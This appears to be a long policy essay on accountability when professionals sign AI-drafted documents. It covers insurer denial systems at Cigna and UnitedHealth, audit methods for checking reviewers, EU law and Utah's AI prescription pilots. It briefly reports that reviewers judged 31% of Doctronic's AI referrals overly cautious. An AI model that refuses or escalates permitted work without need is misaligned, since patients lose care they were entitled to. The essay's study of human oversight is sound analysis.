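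The manufacturer could still argue that the product was not defective. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect, and courts must consider both its instructions and its reasonably foreseeable use. The manufacturer could say that nobody should expect an unchecked draft to be safe. The patient could answer that it is foreseeable that busy physicians will skim drafts. If the manufacturer pays the patient, national law may let it recover part of the money from the physician.

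Students and lawyers' clients gain much less. The directive covers death, physical injury, medically recognized psychological harm, and damage to some property and data. It does not cover money lost for other reasons, a limit that ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) also emphasizes. A client whose appeal fails because it cited an invented case would have to rely on other laws.

According to Product Law Perspective (2026), products already on the market stay under the old rules unless a later substantial modification or update brings them under the new ones. This could cause disputes over AI scribes, because vendors often replace the underlying model, and a routine upgrade might not count as substantial. Unless safety rules set their own threshold, a modification is substantial only if it changes the product's performance, purpose or type in a way the manufacturer did not foresee in its original risk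 assessment, and also increases or changes the danger.

The European Commission also proposed a separate directive on AI liability in 2022 but withdrew it in 2025. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* that Socialist and Green members of the European Parliament called in October for new AI liability rules, while a leading center-right member said the EU's AI Act already provides a full rulebook.

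### Insurers' exclusions for AI

All these rules work only if whoever is liable can pay, which for most professionals depends on insurance. According to a think tank's report described in *Think-tank warns brokers against assuming AI is covered* (Rosanes, 2026), most insurers' policies do not mention AI, which could lead to disputes over claims. A physician with such a policy has a good argument for coverage, because the patient's complaint is still about negligent care.

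Some insurers now explicitly exclude AI. Lucas (2026), in *Why your clients probably aren't covered for AI*, reports that exclusions are spreading through general liability and errors-and-omissions policies. The errors-and-omissions exclusions matter more for professionals, because those policies cover professional mistakes, while general liability policies often already exclude professional services. Rosanes (2026), in *The AI clause that may already be on your contractor client's policy*, counts 2,369 records of generative AI exclusions in force. The article is about contractors, so the number does not show how many physicians or lawyers have lost coverage.

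Insurers have some reason for caution, because one faulty update to a popular AI scribe could put the same error into notes at hundreds of clinics at once, while ordinary malpractice claims arise separately. But an exclusion for any loss connected with AI would be very broad, now that word processors and medical record systems have AI built in. John Doyle, who heads the insurance broker Marsh, said a broad exclusion could create "real confusion and uncertainty" (Saini, 2026, *Broad AI Exclusions in Insurance Policies Could Create Uncertainty, Marsh CEO Says*).

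A broad insurance exclusion would also weaken the case for keeping liability on the signer, because a physician might have to pay a large judgment personally or declare bankruptcy, and the patient might receive little. Insurers could instead charge less to clinics and firms that audit samples of their signed drafts, which would reward prevention and keep money available for people who are harmed. Until policies are clearer, professionals who sign AI drafts should ask their insurer to confirm in writing that their policy covers this work.

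## How to tell whether the professional really decided

Insurers need to know which physicians read their drafts in order to charge careful clinics less, and courts need to know in order to divide blame between a signer and a vendor. A signature shows who accepted responsibility and when, but it is poor evidence that the signer read the draft, since a physician who studied a file for an hour and one who never opened it both sign the same way. Electronic signing makes this worse because one click can sign a whole batch.

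The best-known disputes over whether a signer really decided concern two health insurers, and both involve software that predicts or sorts instead of writing.

### Cigna's PxDx

PxDx, short for "procedure to diagnosis," is software that the insurer Cigna uses to check bills for certain tests and treatments. It checks whether the diagnosis on the bill is one for which Cigna considers the procedure medically necessary. If so, Cigna pays automatically. Otherwise, the claim goes to a medical director, a physician who works for Cigna, to sign the denial.

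In March 2023 ProPublica, a nonprofit newsroom, reported, based on internal documents, that Cigna's physicians had denied more than 300,000 claims this way in two months of 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. That comes to about 100 hours in total, compared with 50,000 hours if they had spent ten minutes on each claim. One former Cigna doctor said that signing a batch of 50 denials took ten seconds.

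Nick van Terheyden, a physician in Maryland, received such a denial for a $350 blood test that had confirmed the vitamin D deficiency his doctor suspected. A second Cigna physician upheld the denial because van Terheyden's records showed no earlier deficiency, which would have been hard to document without a test. Seven months after the test, an outside reviewer found it medically necessary, and Cigna eventually paid.

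Cigna replies on its website that PxDx covers only about 50 low-cost procedures, that the check happens after treatment, and that the process pays 94% of claims automatically. It describes PxDx as simple sorting with no AI, and in its formal answer to a lawsuit, Cigna (2025) denies that PxDx is even an "algorithm." Matching codes is much simpler than writing a denial letter, but the label makes little difference here because a physician can sign whatever the software produces in either case.

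The 94% figure doesn't refute the complaint either. If physicians denied nearly all of the remaining 6%, 300,000 denials would mean PxDx handled about 5 million claims in those two months. Cigna's figure and ProPublica's could therefore both be right.

Cigna responds more directly in the *Joint Scheduling Report Pursuant to Rule 26(f)* (2025), which it filed jointly with the patients suing it in California. Cigna calls the 1.2-second figure inaccurate but offers no alternative, and says its medical directors looked at the procedure, diagnosis code, coverage policy and other basic information before approving a denial. A physician who knows the policy well might do that in several seconds. But a diagnosis code would not have explained why van Terheyden's doctor suspected a deficiency.

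In *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Defendants' Motion to Dismiss* (2025), Judge Dale Drozd of the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of California let part of the patients' case against Cigna go ahead. The patients' health plans promised that a medical director would decide medical necessity. Drozd rejected Cigna's reading that an algorithm could decide "so long as a medical director pushes the button." He added that physicians who spend 1.2 seconds on a request could not even oversee the software. He had to assume at that stage that the patients' allegations were true, so he did not decide whether Cigna's physicians had skipped their review.

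He dismissed the patients' claim for the unpaid benefits themselves. He also ruled that three of the six patients could not challenge the use of PxDx. Cigna had submitted evidence that every PxDx denial comes with a separate letter, and these three had not received one. They suspected that Cigna often hid its use of the system but had no evidence. Patients usually can't tell how an insurer reached its decision.

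By August 2026, Cigna had handed over nearly 2.1 million pages of documents, according to the parties' *Joint Stipulation* (2026). The two sides proposed that the patients ask to represent a larger class by October 29, 2026, and that Cigna respond by January 11, 2027. The trial was already set for November 30, 2027, so a finding on what the physicians did may be a year away.

### UnitedHealth's nH Predict

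The families of two patients who died sued UnitedHealth in 2023, according to Becker's *Judge orders UnitedHealth to hand over documents in AI coverage denial case*. They allege that the company used a program called nH Predict in place of physicians to deny Medicare Advantage patients coverage for care after a hospital stay. The program estimates what care a patient will need. Federal law blocked several of their claims, but a breach of contract claim and a related one survive because UnitedHealth's plan documents stated that "clinical services staff" and "physicians" would make the decisions.

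UnitedHealth Group's *Defendants’ Memorandum in Opposition to Plaintiffs’ Motion to Compel Discovery Responses* (2026) describes nH Predict as a support tool. The company says its care coordinators, who are nurses, therapists and other licensed professionals, may approve care but not deny it. They refer doubtful cases to a physician, who reviews the patient's clinical information individually. About 2,000 coordinators and 122 physicians do this work.

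This arrangement determines who signs a denial, but the program could still influence the outcome. A coordinator might refer a case because the patient has stayed longer than nH Predict estimated, and a physician who sees the estimate might anchor on it. The company's written procedures can't show whether either happens in daily practice.

The U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Order on Motion to Compel Discovery* (2026) gives the families access to much of the relevant evidence. On March 9, Magistrate Judge Shannon Elkins ordered UnitedHealth to produce documents on how nH Predict works and whether its developers meant it to replace physicians' decisions, though she refused to order disclosure of the source code. The company must also produce its AI Review Board's records on the program, and the evaluation, pay and discipline records of the coordinators and medical directors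 who make recommendations on this care. If any of them received a bonus for following the program's estimate, that would be better evidence of who really decided than thousands of signatures.

Her order also cites a Senate investigation that found UnitedHealth's denial rate for care after a hospital stay more than doubled after 2019, when the insurer began using nH Predict and naviHealth, the company that runs the program. That fits the families' account, but naviHealth also brought its own staff and procedures, so the program may not have caused the increase.

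In the latest ruling, on September 1, Elkins let UnitedHealth amend its answer and gave the families until October 14 to name their experts, according to the U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Minute Entry* (2026). UnitedHealth wanted to add a filed-rate defense, which bars some lawsuits over prices that regulators have approved. The families had objected in *Plaintiffs’ Memorandum of Law in Opposition to Defendants’ Motion* (2026) that the deadline had passed more than a year earlier. The defense could limit what the families recover, but it is unrelated to whether physicians made the decisions.

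### Time, edits and overrides

Outside a lawsuit, an employer or regulator usually has to rely on statistics. The easiest to collect is the time a signer spends on each decision. If an insurer's physician reviews 200 files in an eight-hour day without breaks, each file gets 144 seconds, enough to read about 600 words at 250 words a minute. If each file is 8,000 words long, which would take about half an hour to read, the physician cannot have read them in full.

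Time is much weaker evidence that someone did read a file, because a document can stay open while the physician answers email. Averages also hide differences between cases. A physician who spends 30 seconds on each of 190 simple files and 38 minutes on each of ten difficult ones also averages about 144 seconds, and may be doing the job well. An auditor should therefore compare the time spent on each file with its length and difficulty.

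Employers can also use the same data to discourage careful review. *A Doctor at Cigna Said Her Bosses Pressured Her* (Rucker and Armstrong, 2024) describes Dr. Debby Day, a Cigna medical director who says her bosses warned her in late 2020 to work faster or risk being fired. In one file, she noticed that a nurse had listed a mother as the patient instead of her newborn, who needed an epilepsy evaluation, and correcting the mistake avoided an almost certain denial. Dashboards from early 2022 listed four minutes for a prior authorization decision, according to a copy of the article posted by PNHP, a physicians' group. Cigna said that the reporters' copy of the dashboard was inaccurate and that the company judges productivity on more than one spreadsheet.

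The share of drafts that signers edit means little without an independent estimate of how many drafts contain errors, because a low rate could reflect either excellent drafts or inattentive signers. If 5% of 10,000 drafts contain an error and signers edit 2% of the 10,000, at least 300 faulty documents go out, even if every edit fixes an error. If half the edits only improve the wording, that minimum rises to 400. Rewarding signers for editing will probably lead them to make more trivial changes.

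An override is a decision in which the signer rejects the software's recommendation. Suppose software is wrong in 2% of cases and a physician signs 500 of its recommendations without overriding any. The chance that all 500 were right is about 1 in 24,000 (0.98^500), so the physician almost certainly approved some mistakes. But a high override rate isn't proof of good judgment, because the physician may be rejecting correct recommendations. The direction of the overrides also matters, because a physician who changes approvals to denials but never the reverse may be following the employer's interests.

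For PxDx, the relevant figure would be how often a medical director refused to sign a denial after the codes failed to match. Cigna's website doesn't give that figure, though it does give the share of claims that the process pays automatically.

### Appeals, repeated wording and explanations

Reversals on appeal are useful evidence because someone else has reviewed the decision. But Cigna expected only 5% of patients to appeal a PxDx denial, according to a company document that ProPublica obtained, and the patients who appeal may not be typical.

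Suppose an insurer issues 1,000 denials, of which 100 are wrong, and 50 patients appeal. If those 50 are a random sample, about five were wrongly denied, and the reversal rate is 10%. If patients with strong cases are much more likely to appeal, 40 of the 50 might win, for a reversal rate of 80%. The insurer made the same number of mistakes in both cases. In either case, it could report that at least 96% of its denials stood, even though at least 60 patients never got the coverage they were owed.

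A reversal doesn't always mean that the first reviewer was careless, because the patient's doctor may have sent new records. Cigna says its medical directors overturn denials when an appeal shows that the service was necessary. An upheld denial is also weak evidence of a careful first review if the second reviewer works the same way as the first. Van Terheyden lost his first appeal inside the company.

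Near-identical text across many cases suggests that nobody considered them individually. Day told Rucker and Armstrong that some colleagues kept up by denying requests quickly, which they could do by cutting and pasting. Still, two patients who fail the same criterion for the same reason should probably get similar letters. Language models have also made this test less useful, because they can word the same generic reason differently every time. The IEP generators in the Georgetown tests, for example, varied their plans but usually kept the 80% target.

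A more informative check is whether the reasons fit only one case. An auditor could remove the names from five denials, give a colleague the five patient files, and ask which denial belongs to which file. Someone guessing at random would have a 1 in 120 chance of matching all five correctly. Nobody seems to have tried this test on AI drafts. Drafts would also pass if the model copied a few details from each file, even if the signer contributed nothing.

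Asking signers to explain a decision without the draft in front of them tests their understanding more directly. Elena's teacher could explain how Elena's progress led to the target of 27 words, but a teacher who had merely approved a chatbot's goal might be able to say only that it was measurable.

People are good at inventing reasons, so a signer's explanation doesn't prove that the signer made the decision. In *Failure to Detect Mismatches Between Intention and Outcome in a Simple Decision Task* (2005), Johansson, Hall and colleagues asked participants to choose the more attractive of two photographed faces, then secretly handed some of them the other photograph. Most of the time the participants didn't notice, and they explained a choice they had never made. A signer who did make the decision may also be unable to explain it later, since a physician who reviewed 200 files on Monday may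 remember none of them by Friday. An auditor should question the signer on the day of the decision, let the signer consult the file but not the draft, and ask about a fact the draft left out.

### Planting errors

An employer can measure how many errors signers catch by deliberately adding errors to the drafts. Airport security agencies similarly insert images of weapons into X-ray scans of luggage. Biro's experiment with faulty replies to patients used the same method, but an audit can test a clinic's own staff on the documents they normally sign.

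If a reviewer catches 12 of 20 planted errors, the best estimate of the catch rate is 60%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 39% to 78%. If 5% of real drafts contain an error, then at those catch rates between 1.1% and 3.1% of signed documents would still contain one. With 60 caught out of 100, the interval narrows to about 50% to 69%. A hospital therefore shouldn't punish a reviewer for catching 12 of 20 when a colleague caught 15. It can learn more by combining the results of a whole department.

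The planted errors have to resemble real ones. A reviewer who catches misspelled drug names may still miss an invented symptom or a missing complaint, so the audit should include omissions and report them separately. Reviewers who suspect a test may be more careful than usual, so the audit would overstate how many errors they normally catch. If they never know which drafts are tests, they may stay more careful, which would improve their reviews.

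The main danger is that a planted error ends up in a patient's chart or a court filing. Hospitals should use copies of charts or software that blocks a test draft from becoming final, and law firms should use closed cases. A school could give its staff a practice plan for a made-up student, though they would then know it was a test.

### Which records to keep

California's Senate Bill 524, in force since January 2026, offers a model from police work. As with a visit note, AI can draft an officer's arrest report from a recording, and other people then rely on it. In 2025 the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, criticized Axon's Draft One, a popular product for police, for not keeping the AI's original draft. Without that draft, a defense lawyer can't tell whether a mistaken sentence came from the software or the officer.

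The law requires a police report written wholly or partly with AI to disclose that fact and name the program. The officer must sign to verify that they reviewed the contents and that the facts are true. The agency must keep the first AI draft for as long as it keeps the official report. It must also keep an audit trail showing who used the AI and which video and audio recordings it used.

Clinics, insurers, schools and law firms could adopt the same rules, but they should also record which sources the signer opened. Suppose two physicians at an insurer each sign an AI-drafted denial of rehabilitation without changing a word. One opened the surgeon's letter and the therapist's notes, and recorded why she rejected the surgeon's argument for two more weeks. The other opened only the summary. The first drafts, final versions and signatures would look the same, so someone with only the records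 SB 524 requires could not tell the two reviews apart.

The record should also contain the changes between the first draft and the final version, and any judgment the signer wrote down before reading the draft. Software can log most of this automatically. The log can help show that a review was skipped, but it is weaker evidence that a review was done well, because someone could click through every source without reading it.

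### Privilege, surveillance and cost

Lawyers can resist handing over drafts and prompts, because the work-product rule generally protects what they prepare for a lawsuit. But keeping a record doesn't require giving it to the other side. A judge who finds a false citation can ask the lawyer which sources they opened, and can inspect a disputed draft privately if the answer is unconvincing. The Sixth Circuit asked Farris's lawyer how he had checked his briefs but did not ask for his legal strategy.

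Hospitals have a similar concern about audits, because a patient's lawyer could tell a jury that physicians missed, say, 40% of the planted errors. Many states protect hospital peer review from disclosure in malpractice cases. This lets hospitals study their mistakes without creating evidence against themselves, but it also keeps injured patients from learning about known problems. A fair compromise would protect the audit results but give patients the draft and the log for their own note.

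The objection about surveillance is harder to answer because a log of every source a physician opens also shows how fast the physician works. ProPublica reported that Cigna's medical directors received a monthly scorecard of how many PxDx cases they had handled. Employers could let only auditors see individual logs, and only for a random sample or after a complaint. They could also ban using the logs to set speed targets. Elkins made a similar distinction in the U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota when she ordered records for the employees who make care recommendations but refused to open the disciplinary files of everyone at naviHealth.

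Having people check drafts costs much more than storing them. If a physician who earns $150 an hour rereads 50 files a month at half an hour each, the audit costs $3,750 a month. For an insurer that issues 3,000 denials a month, that is $1.25 per denial, a small expense. The same audit would be a serious expense for a small practice or a school with two special education teachers, so a medical group or school district should audit a sample across many sites.

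Alan Muney, who developed PxDx, told ProPublica that manual review of every rejection would be an "administrative hassle" and would require many more medical directors. For a test that costs a few hundred dollars, the review might cost more than the insurer saves. That is a reason to pay the claim, as Cigna once did, or to write a clear exclusion into the plan. It doesn't justify promising patients that a physician will decide and then having the physician just click to approve the denial.

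### Limits on questioning the decision-maker

Even when the records are good, a person may want to question the signer under oath, and patients' lawyers and parents often can. Cigna witnesses have been giving depositions since April 2026. In many lawsuits over employer health plans, however, judges look mainly at the file the insurer compiled when it made its decision. If that file doesn't show what the physician read, the patient may have no other way to find out.

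Judges and senior officials have much stronger protection. After *Morgan*, courts generally refuse to examine how an official reached a decision. In *Citizens to Preserve Overton Park v. Volpe* (1971), the U.S. Supreme Court said that anyone who wants to question an official who has made formal findings needs a strong showing of bad faith or improper behavior. Without formal findings, questioning the official may be the only way to review the decision.

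Without this protection, losing parties would call judges to testify after every case, and officials might stop discussing their doubts with staff. But the rule depends on written findings being a fair sign that the official considered the case. AI can now write detailed findings in seconds for an official who has read nothing, and those findings would help protect the official from questions. Agencies could reduce this risk without asking officials about their thinking by publishing workload figures, such as how many decisions each official signs in a day and the average length of the files.

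### The European *SCHUFA* ruling

European law instead regulates decisions according to how much influence the software had. Under Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation, people generally have a right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. Companies can try to avoid this rule by having a person approve what the software recommends.

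SCHUFA is a German company that calculates scores predicting whether people will repay their debts. A woman who had been refused a loan asked it to explain her score and delete some of her data. SCHUFA told her the score and described its method in general terms, but treated the details as a trade secret. It argued that it only supplied information and that its customers, such as banks, made the decisions.

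The European Court of Justice disagreed in December 2023. It held that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to offer a contract. According to the German court that had referred the case, a low score almost always led a bank to refuse a consumer loan. The judges also worried that if only the bank's refusal counted as the decision, the woman could demand an explanation only from the bank, which didn't know how SCHUFA had calculated the score.

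The ruling concerned a numerical score, so it is uncertain whether it applies to an AI-drafted denial. Its reasoning applies fairly well to an insurer's physician who signs nearly every denial the software proposes. Drozd reached a similar conclusion about Cigna, but he relied on the wording of a health plan. American law has no general rule like Article 22.

Courts also need a test for "draws strongly". They could look, as the German court did, at how often the person departs from the software's recommendation, but a careful reviewer will also agree almost every time if the software is almost always right. To tell that reviewer from one who approves without looking, a court would need to see what the reviewer did when the software was wrong.

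## Whether a human signature should always be required

If software is nearly always right, a careful reviewer will agree with it nearly every time. Judges, scholars, physicians and software companies have given four different answers to the question of what the reviewer's signature adds in that case.

### The four positions

Chief Judge Elrod answered in *Fletcher* that the duties attached to a signature are already enough. A rule that makes the signer responsible for a document covers every way of producing a false one, including ways nobody has thought of yet. Signers can adjust their checking to each case, while a regulator who writes rules about a technology has to guess what it will do in two years. The signer is also a known person who stands to lose something if the document is false.

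Ben Green, a researcher at the University of Michigan, argues that required human review mostly fails. For *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), he surveyed 41 policies and concluded that people cannot do the oversight these policies require. Such a policy can be worse than none, because it lets an agency buy a faulty tool on the promise that someone will catch the mistakes, then blame that person. Green would instead require the agency to justify using the algorithm at all, show evidence that its form of human review works, and get public approval before starting. Under the same rule, an insurer would have to prove that its physicians catch wrong denials before it let them sign any that AI drafted.

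*Flow-by-Flow* (Naito, 2026) gives a further reason to expect failure. Reviewers can properly check documents only while the total time needed stays within their available hours. If the workload grows by 30% a year, doubling the number of reviewers delays overload by only 2.6 years. The model is theoretical, and Naito limits it to fields where anyone can submit documents, such as court filings. It does not cover a hospital whose caseload limits the number of notes.

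Others think AI should stay out of some judgments altogether. The law professors Kiel Brennan-Marquez and Stephen Henderson, in *Artificial Intelligence and Role-Reversible Judgment* (2019), argue that people who judge others should be open to the same kind of judgment. A judge who sends someone to prison could in principle stand trial, unlike a machine. Making AI more accurate would not answer this objection. Georgia's advice against using AI for IEPs and Judge Schlegel's wish for a human being who struggles with the case are more practical versions of it.

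The remaining position is that AI should decide alone wherever it does better than people. Its supporters point out that reviewers cost money, that patients have to wait for the review, and that reviewers sometimes replace a right answer with a wrong one. Medicine has a precedent. Slides published by BOC list IDx-DR, a system that screens for diabetic eye disease, as the first autonomous AI to receive federal clearance, in 2018.

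### How accurate AI is alone

Recent evidence comes from Microsoft's MAI-DxO, a diagnostic system described in *Science* in October 2026. Reuters' *Microsoft develops AI tool that can diagnose ‘sequentially’ like a doctor* (2026) explains that it simulates a panel of clinical experts. The system chooses questions about the patient's history, orders tests based on the answers, and revises its hypotheses as results come in.

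Microsoft's AI diagnostic system found the expected diagnosis in 83% of 304 very hard cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, according to EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026). Physicians scored 36% with textbooks and online references and 22% without them. On more typical emergency department cases, the system scored 80% and physicians 47%.

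The emergency result matters more for everyday practice. Very hard cases usually go to specialists or teams, and the physicians in the comparison were generalists working alone, as Сизов (2026) points out in *Microsoft каже, що їхній штучний інтелект перевершує діагностику лікарів у складних випадках*, a Ukrainian report based on TechCrunch. He adds that much of the improvement came from stronger underlying models, and some from Microsoft's coordinating software. Newer models may therefore widen the gap.

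Simulated cases leave out much of what happens with real patients, who may forget which pills they take, play down their drinking or refuse a biopsy. Journals choose cases with a striking diagnosis, so these cases cannot show how often the system would wrongly diagnose disease in healthy people. The study also measured diagnosis rather than treatment, and a correct diagnosis can still lead to a treatment the patient does not want. Microsoft plans a study at Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston but has given no start date. Patients would talk to the system, and researchers would compare its assessments with those of physicians.

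### Whether a reviewer improves on AI

Microsoft compared its system with individual physicians, so we need other studies to learn what a physician's review would add. Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, gave 50 physicians written cases. Physicians with access to GPT-4 scored 76%, and those without it scored 74%. GPT-4 alone scored 16 percentage points higher than the physicians without it. In the later trial by Everett and colleagues, AI helped physicians much more, but they still did no better than the AI alone.

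*When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments from many fields. On average, people working with AI did worse than the better of the two alone. The combination tended to do better than either alone when the person was the stronger of the two, and worse than the AI alone when the AI was stronger. The losses came mainly on tasks that involved making a decision, and results were better when people and AI were creating something, such as a text. This gives some support for letting AI word a document while keeping its advice out of the decision, though most of the experiments used systems far weaker than today's.

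The pattern arises because a more accurate AI leaves the reviewer fewer errors to fix and more correct decisions to spoil. Suppose a reviewer catches 40% of an AI's errors but also overturns 2% of its correct decisions. If the AI gets 100 of every 1,000 decisions wrong, the reviewer fixes 40 and spoils 18, which leaves 78 errors. If a better AI gets only 30 wrong, the same reviewer, working at the same rates, fixes 12 and spoils about 19, which leaves about 37 errors, seven more than without review.

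An employer could keep the reviewer but limit what the reviewer may change. For example, if an insurer's physician can turn a denial into an approval but not the reverse, the physician's changes will never deprive a patient of needed care, though some mistaken approvals will cost the insurer money.

Naito also answers the claim that weak review is acceptable when AI errs less often than people. He argues that the number of failures matters more than the rate in fields where mistakes do severe harm. If AI halves the error rate while the number of decisions triples, failures rise by half. This argument is persuasive for court filings, since many extra briefs burden everyone, but less so for medicine, because some of the extra patients would otherwise have received no care, and going without a blood pressure drug is also dangerous.

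### Utah's trial of AI prescription renewals

Utah is testing AI decisions on patients under an agreement it signed in January 2026 with Doctronic, a health technology company. Utah Department of Commerce's *Utah and Doctronic Announce Groundbreaking Partnership for AI Prescription Medication Renewals* (2026) calls this the first state-approved program to let AI legally take part in decisions on prescription renewals. Associated Press' *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026) reports that state and federal law do not allow AI to handle prescriptions, but that Utah waived its own requirements and the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) signaled that it did not plan to intervene.

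A patient confirms their identity on a website and answers a chatbot's questions about their medical history. The chatbot checks a national pharmacy database for a valid prescription. It then renews the prescription or transfers the patient to one of the company's physicians, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). Medical Economics (2026) reports that each renewal costs $4.

Doctronic's AI system in Utah can renew about 190 drugs for 30, 60 or 90 days. *Utah’s Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (2026) lists treatments for high blood pressure, diabetes and depression among them, and Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* adds birth control. The company left out all injectable drugs. The system may not renew controlled substances, start a new drug or change a treatment plan.

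Physicians are supposed to check less as the trial goes on. They review the first 250 patients' renewals before the pharmacy receives them and the next 1,000 patients' afterward, according to *Utah Steps into Autonomous AI Medicine with Prescription Renewal Pilot Program*, from Stanford's Freeman Spogli Institute. Healthesystems also reports that every renewal is reviewed in the second phase, but Fierce Healthcare reports that the company will check only a 10% sample. Medical Economics describes the initial check as covering 250 decisions in each class of drug, which is much stricter than 250 patients overall. Pharmacists can refer any renewal to a Doctronic physician at any stage.

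In the first phase, a licensed practitioner authorizes each renewal and answers for it in the usual way. Later, no physician will approve renewals beforehand, so an injured patient would have to seek redress mainly from the company. Politico reported at the launch that Doctronic had malpractice insurance covering the AI. Slides from the State of Utah list changes to the terms and conditions "to clarify liability" among later improvements, which suggests the original terms were unclear.

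In May, Doctronic released results for the first five months. The AI recommended renewal in 72% of cases, and the reviewing physician agreed with 91% of those recommendations. When that physician wanted more information, a second physician looked at the case. At least one of the two approved 97% of the recommended renewals.

The 97% figure overstates the system's performance. A second physician reviewed only the cases that the first had not approved, so this review could raise the approval rate but not lower it. Both physicians worked for Doctronic. They also judged each case on the information the AI had gathered, so a symptom it never asked about could not count against it.

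In the other 28% of cases, the AI sent the patient to a physician, and the reviewers thought 31% of these referrals were overly cautious. Adam Oskowitz, one of the founders, told Fierce Healthcare that the company can "tune the system" to approve more. If it does so as reviews become less frequent, the early results will come from a more cautious system than the one patients are using.

About three months into the trial, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* reported that the office had not been told of any serious safety incidents. Doctronic rated none of the disagreements between its system and the supervising clinicians above "minor-to-moderate risk." An outside test found weaknesses that someone could deliberately exploit. The office had no robust evidence of benefits yet, only anecdotes about round-the-clock service and help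 in several languages.

A clean record at this stage proves little. Even if the AI had seriously harmed none of the 250 patients, the true rate of serious harm could still be as high as about 1.2%, with 95% confidence. Physicians also approved every renewal before it went out, so the record reflects their work as well as the AI's. The trial was still in its first phase after seven months. The state has since begun an independent evaluation and removed one drug from the list.

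### New prescriptions for acne

A second Utah trial goes further by letting the AI start treatment. ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026) describes an app from Nolla Health that prescribes creams and gels to adults with non-severe acne. A physician approves each prescription for the first 100 patients. For the next 500, the AI issues prescriptions itself and a physician reviews them daily. After that, physicians check a weekly sample.

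The app can choose only from treatments approved in advance, much like those in a hospital's order set. Finding a mistake a day late is also tolerable with an acne cream, but not with a heart drug. The company says clinicians agreed with over 96% of the system's recommendations in real cases. The company's chief medical advisor is on the physician team overseeing the trial, so an outside review would be more convincing.

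### Objections from physicians and the law

The Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) wrote to the state in April that it had learned of the Doctronic agreement only after the fact. It asked for an immediate suspension, citing patient safety. KSL's *Should AI be allowed to renew prescriptions?* reports that the state declined. In its reply, the Utah Department of Commerce (2026) defended the safeguards and promised to involve the board more. The two have since formed a working group.

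Physicians have good reason to worry about prescription renewals in particular. A renewal request may be a patient's only contact with a clinic all year, and the physician may notice then that the patient has lost weight or no longer needs the drug. But many physicians approve renewals from a list without speaking to anyone, so a fair comparison would be with renewals as busy clinics handle them.

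Whether a human signature should be required depends largely on which records the AI can access. A pharmacy database shows which drugs a patient collected, but not the result of last month's kidney test. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (2026) considers whether Doctronic should need access to the health record kept by the patient's regular clinic. The state later listed improved record requirements among its changes to the trial.

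The FSMB workgroup on AI has made no recommendations yet. Its task covers regulatory sandboxes, which are temporary exemptions from state law, and the standard of care that should apply to an AI tool. The question is becoming urgent because Delaware, Kansas, Texas and Utah had created sandboxes for health care by June 2026, and seven more states had bills pending, according to the BOC slides. In Utah, the state's AI office gave permission instead of the medical board. If a state removes the signing physician, the board also loses the only person it could discipline.

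No state can waive federal law. Sara Gerke, a law professor at the University of Illinois, asked in ASCO AI in Oncology whether Nolla's app is a medical device that needs FDA review, and whether only licensed people may prescribe its drugs. Representative David Schweikert's Healthy Technology Act, introduced in January 2025, would settle the second question by letting AI count as a prescriber if a state authorizes it and the FDA approves, clears or authorizes the technology. The bill would not settle who pays when a prescription harms someone.

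A middle option between signing every prescription and signing none is for a clinician to set limits within which an AI can prescribe. The BOC slides describe UpDoc, an AI agent cleared by the FDA in December 2025, which adjusts patients' insulin doses in this way. The clinician is accountable for the limits but does not approve each dose.

### An AI-based law firm in England

England has tried something similar in law. In 2025 the Solicitors Regulation Authority, which licenses law firms in England and Wales, authorized Garfield.Law, a firm that uses AI to help small businesses recover unpaid debts of up to £10,000. The AI drafts the letters and court forms for the small claims process.

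Named solicitors remain accountable for the firm's systems and for anything that goes wrong, and the regulator did not license the software itself. The AI may not suggest case law, which prevents the case-law errors that have embarrassed many American lawyers, and it takes no step without the client's approval. One of the founders, a solicitor, planned to check every document at first and only samples later.

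The schedule resembles Utah's, but the firm's solicitors always have a license at stake. Mistakes in the firm's work are also easier to catch, because the debtor can dispute the claim and a judge decides it if the two sides do not settle. A renewal for the wrong drug has no opposing party to challenge it, only a pharmacist who may not notice the error.

### What a signature provides besides accuracy

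When a decision goes against patients or parents, they often want to know why, and they want to ask someone who can be embarrassed by a bad answer. AI can give reasons, but they may not be the ones that produced the result. A company could have an employee answer questions about the system, but that person could describe how the software works in general and still be unable to explain why it refused a particular man two more weeks of rehabilitation.

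People also have a right to be heard before the government takes something important from them. In *Goldberg v. Kelly* (1970), the U.S. Supreme Court required New York to hold a hearing before it cut off a family's welfare payments. The Court held that letters were not enough, partly because people who write a letter cannot adjust their argument to what seems to concern the decision maker. A chatbot could arguably do better than a letter, since it can ask about whatever is unclear, at any hour and in many languages.

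Six years later, in *Mathews v. Eldridge*, the Court weighed the value of extra procedure largely by how many mistakes it would prevent. On that reasoning, the case for a human hearing gets weaker as AI gets more accurate. But a hearing also puts the person in front of someone with the authority to make an exception. A mother who missed a deadline because her son was in the hospital may have no argument under the rule, so she needs someone who can waive it.

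Doctronic's patients consent to some of the risk because they choose the chatbot, know that it is AI and can see a physician instead. That choice means less in a rural county where the next appointment is four months away. A patient whose insurer denies care has not chosen the insurer's software, which is a good reason to require more human review for denials than for renewals.

### Why an IEP is different

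These reasons are strongest for the IEP, because the child's parents are members of the team that decides. An AI could not fill the parents' role even if it wrote better goals than any teacher. Parents must also consent before a district provides special education to their child for the first time.

Accuracy may be the wrong measure. Suppose an AI predicts, correctly, that Elena would learn six more long words by spring if she left science class twice a week for extra reading lessons. Science is the one subject she looks forward to, and her parents think that losing it would make her hate school. The prediction helps the team see what Elena would give up with each choice, but they still have to judge how much the six words are worth, and a different family might reasonably choose the lessons.

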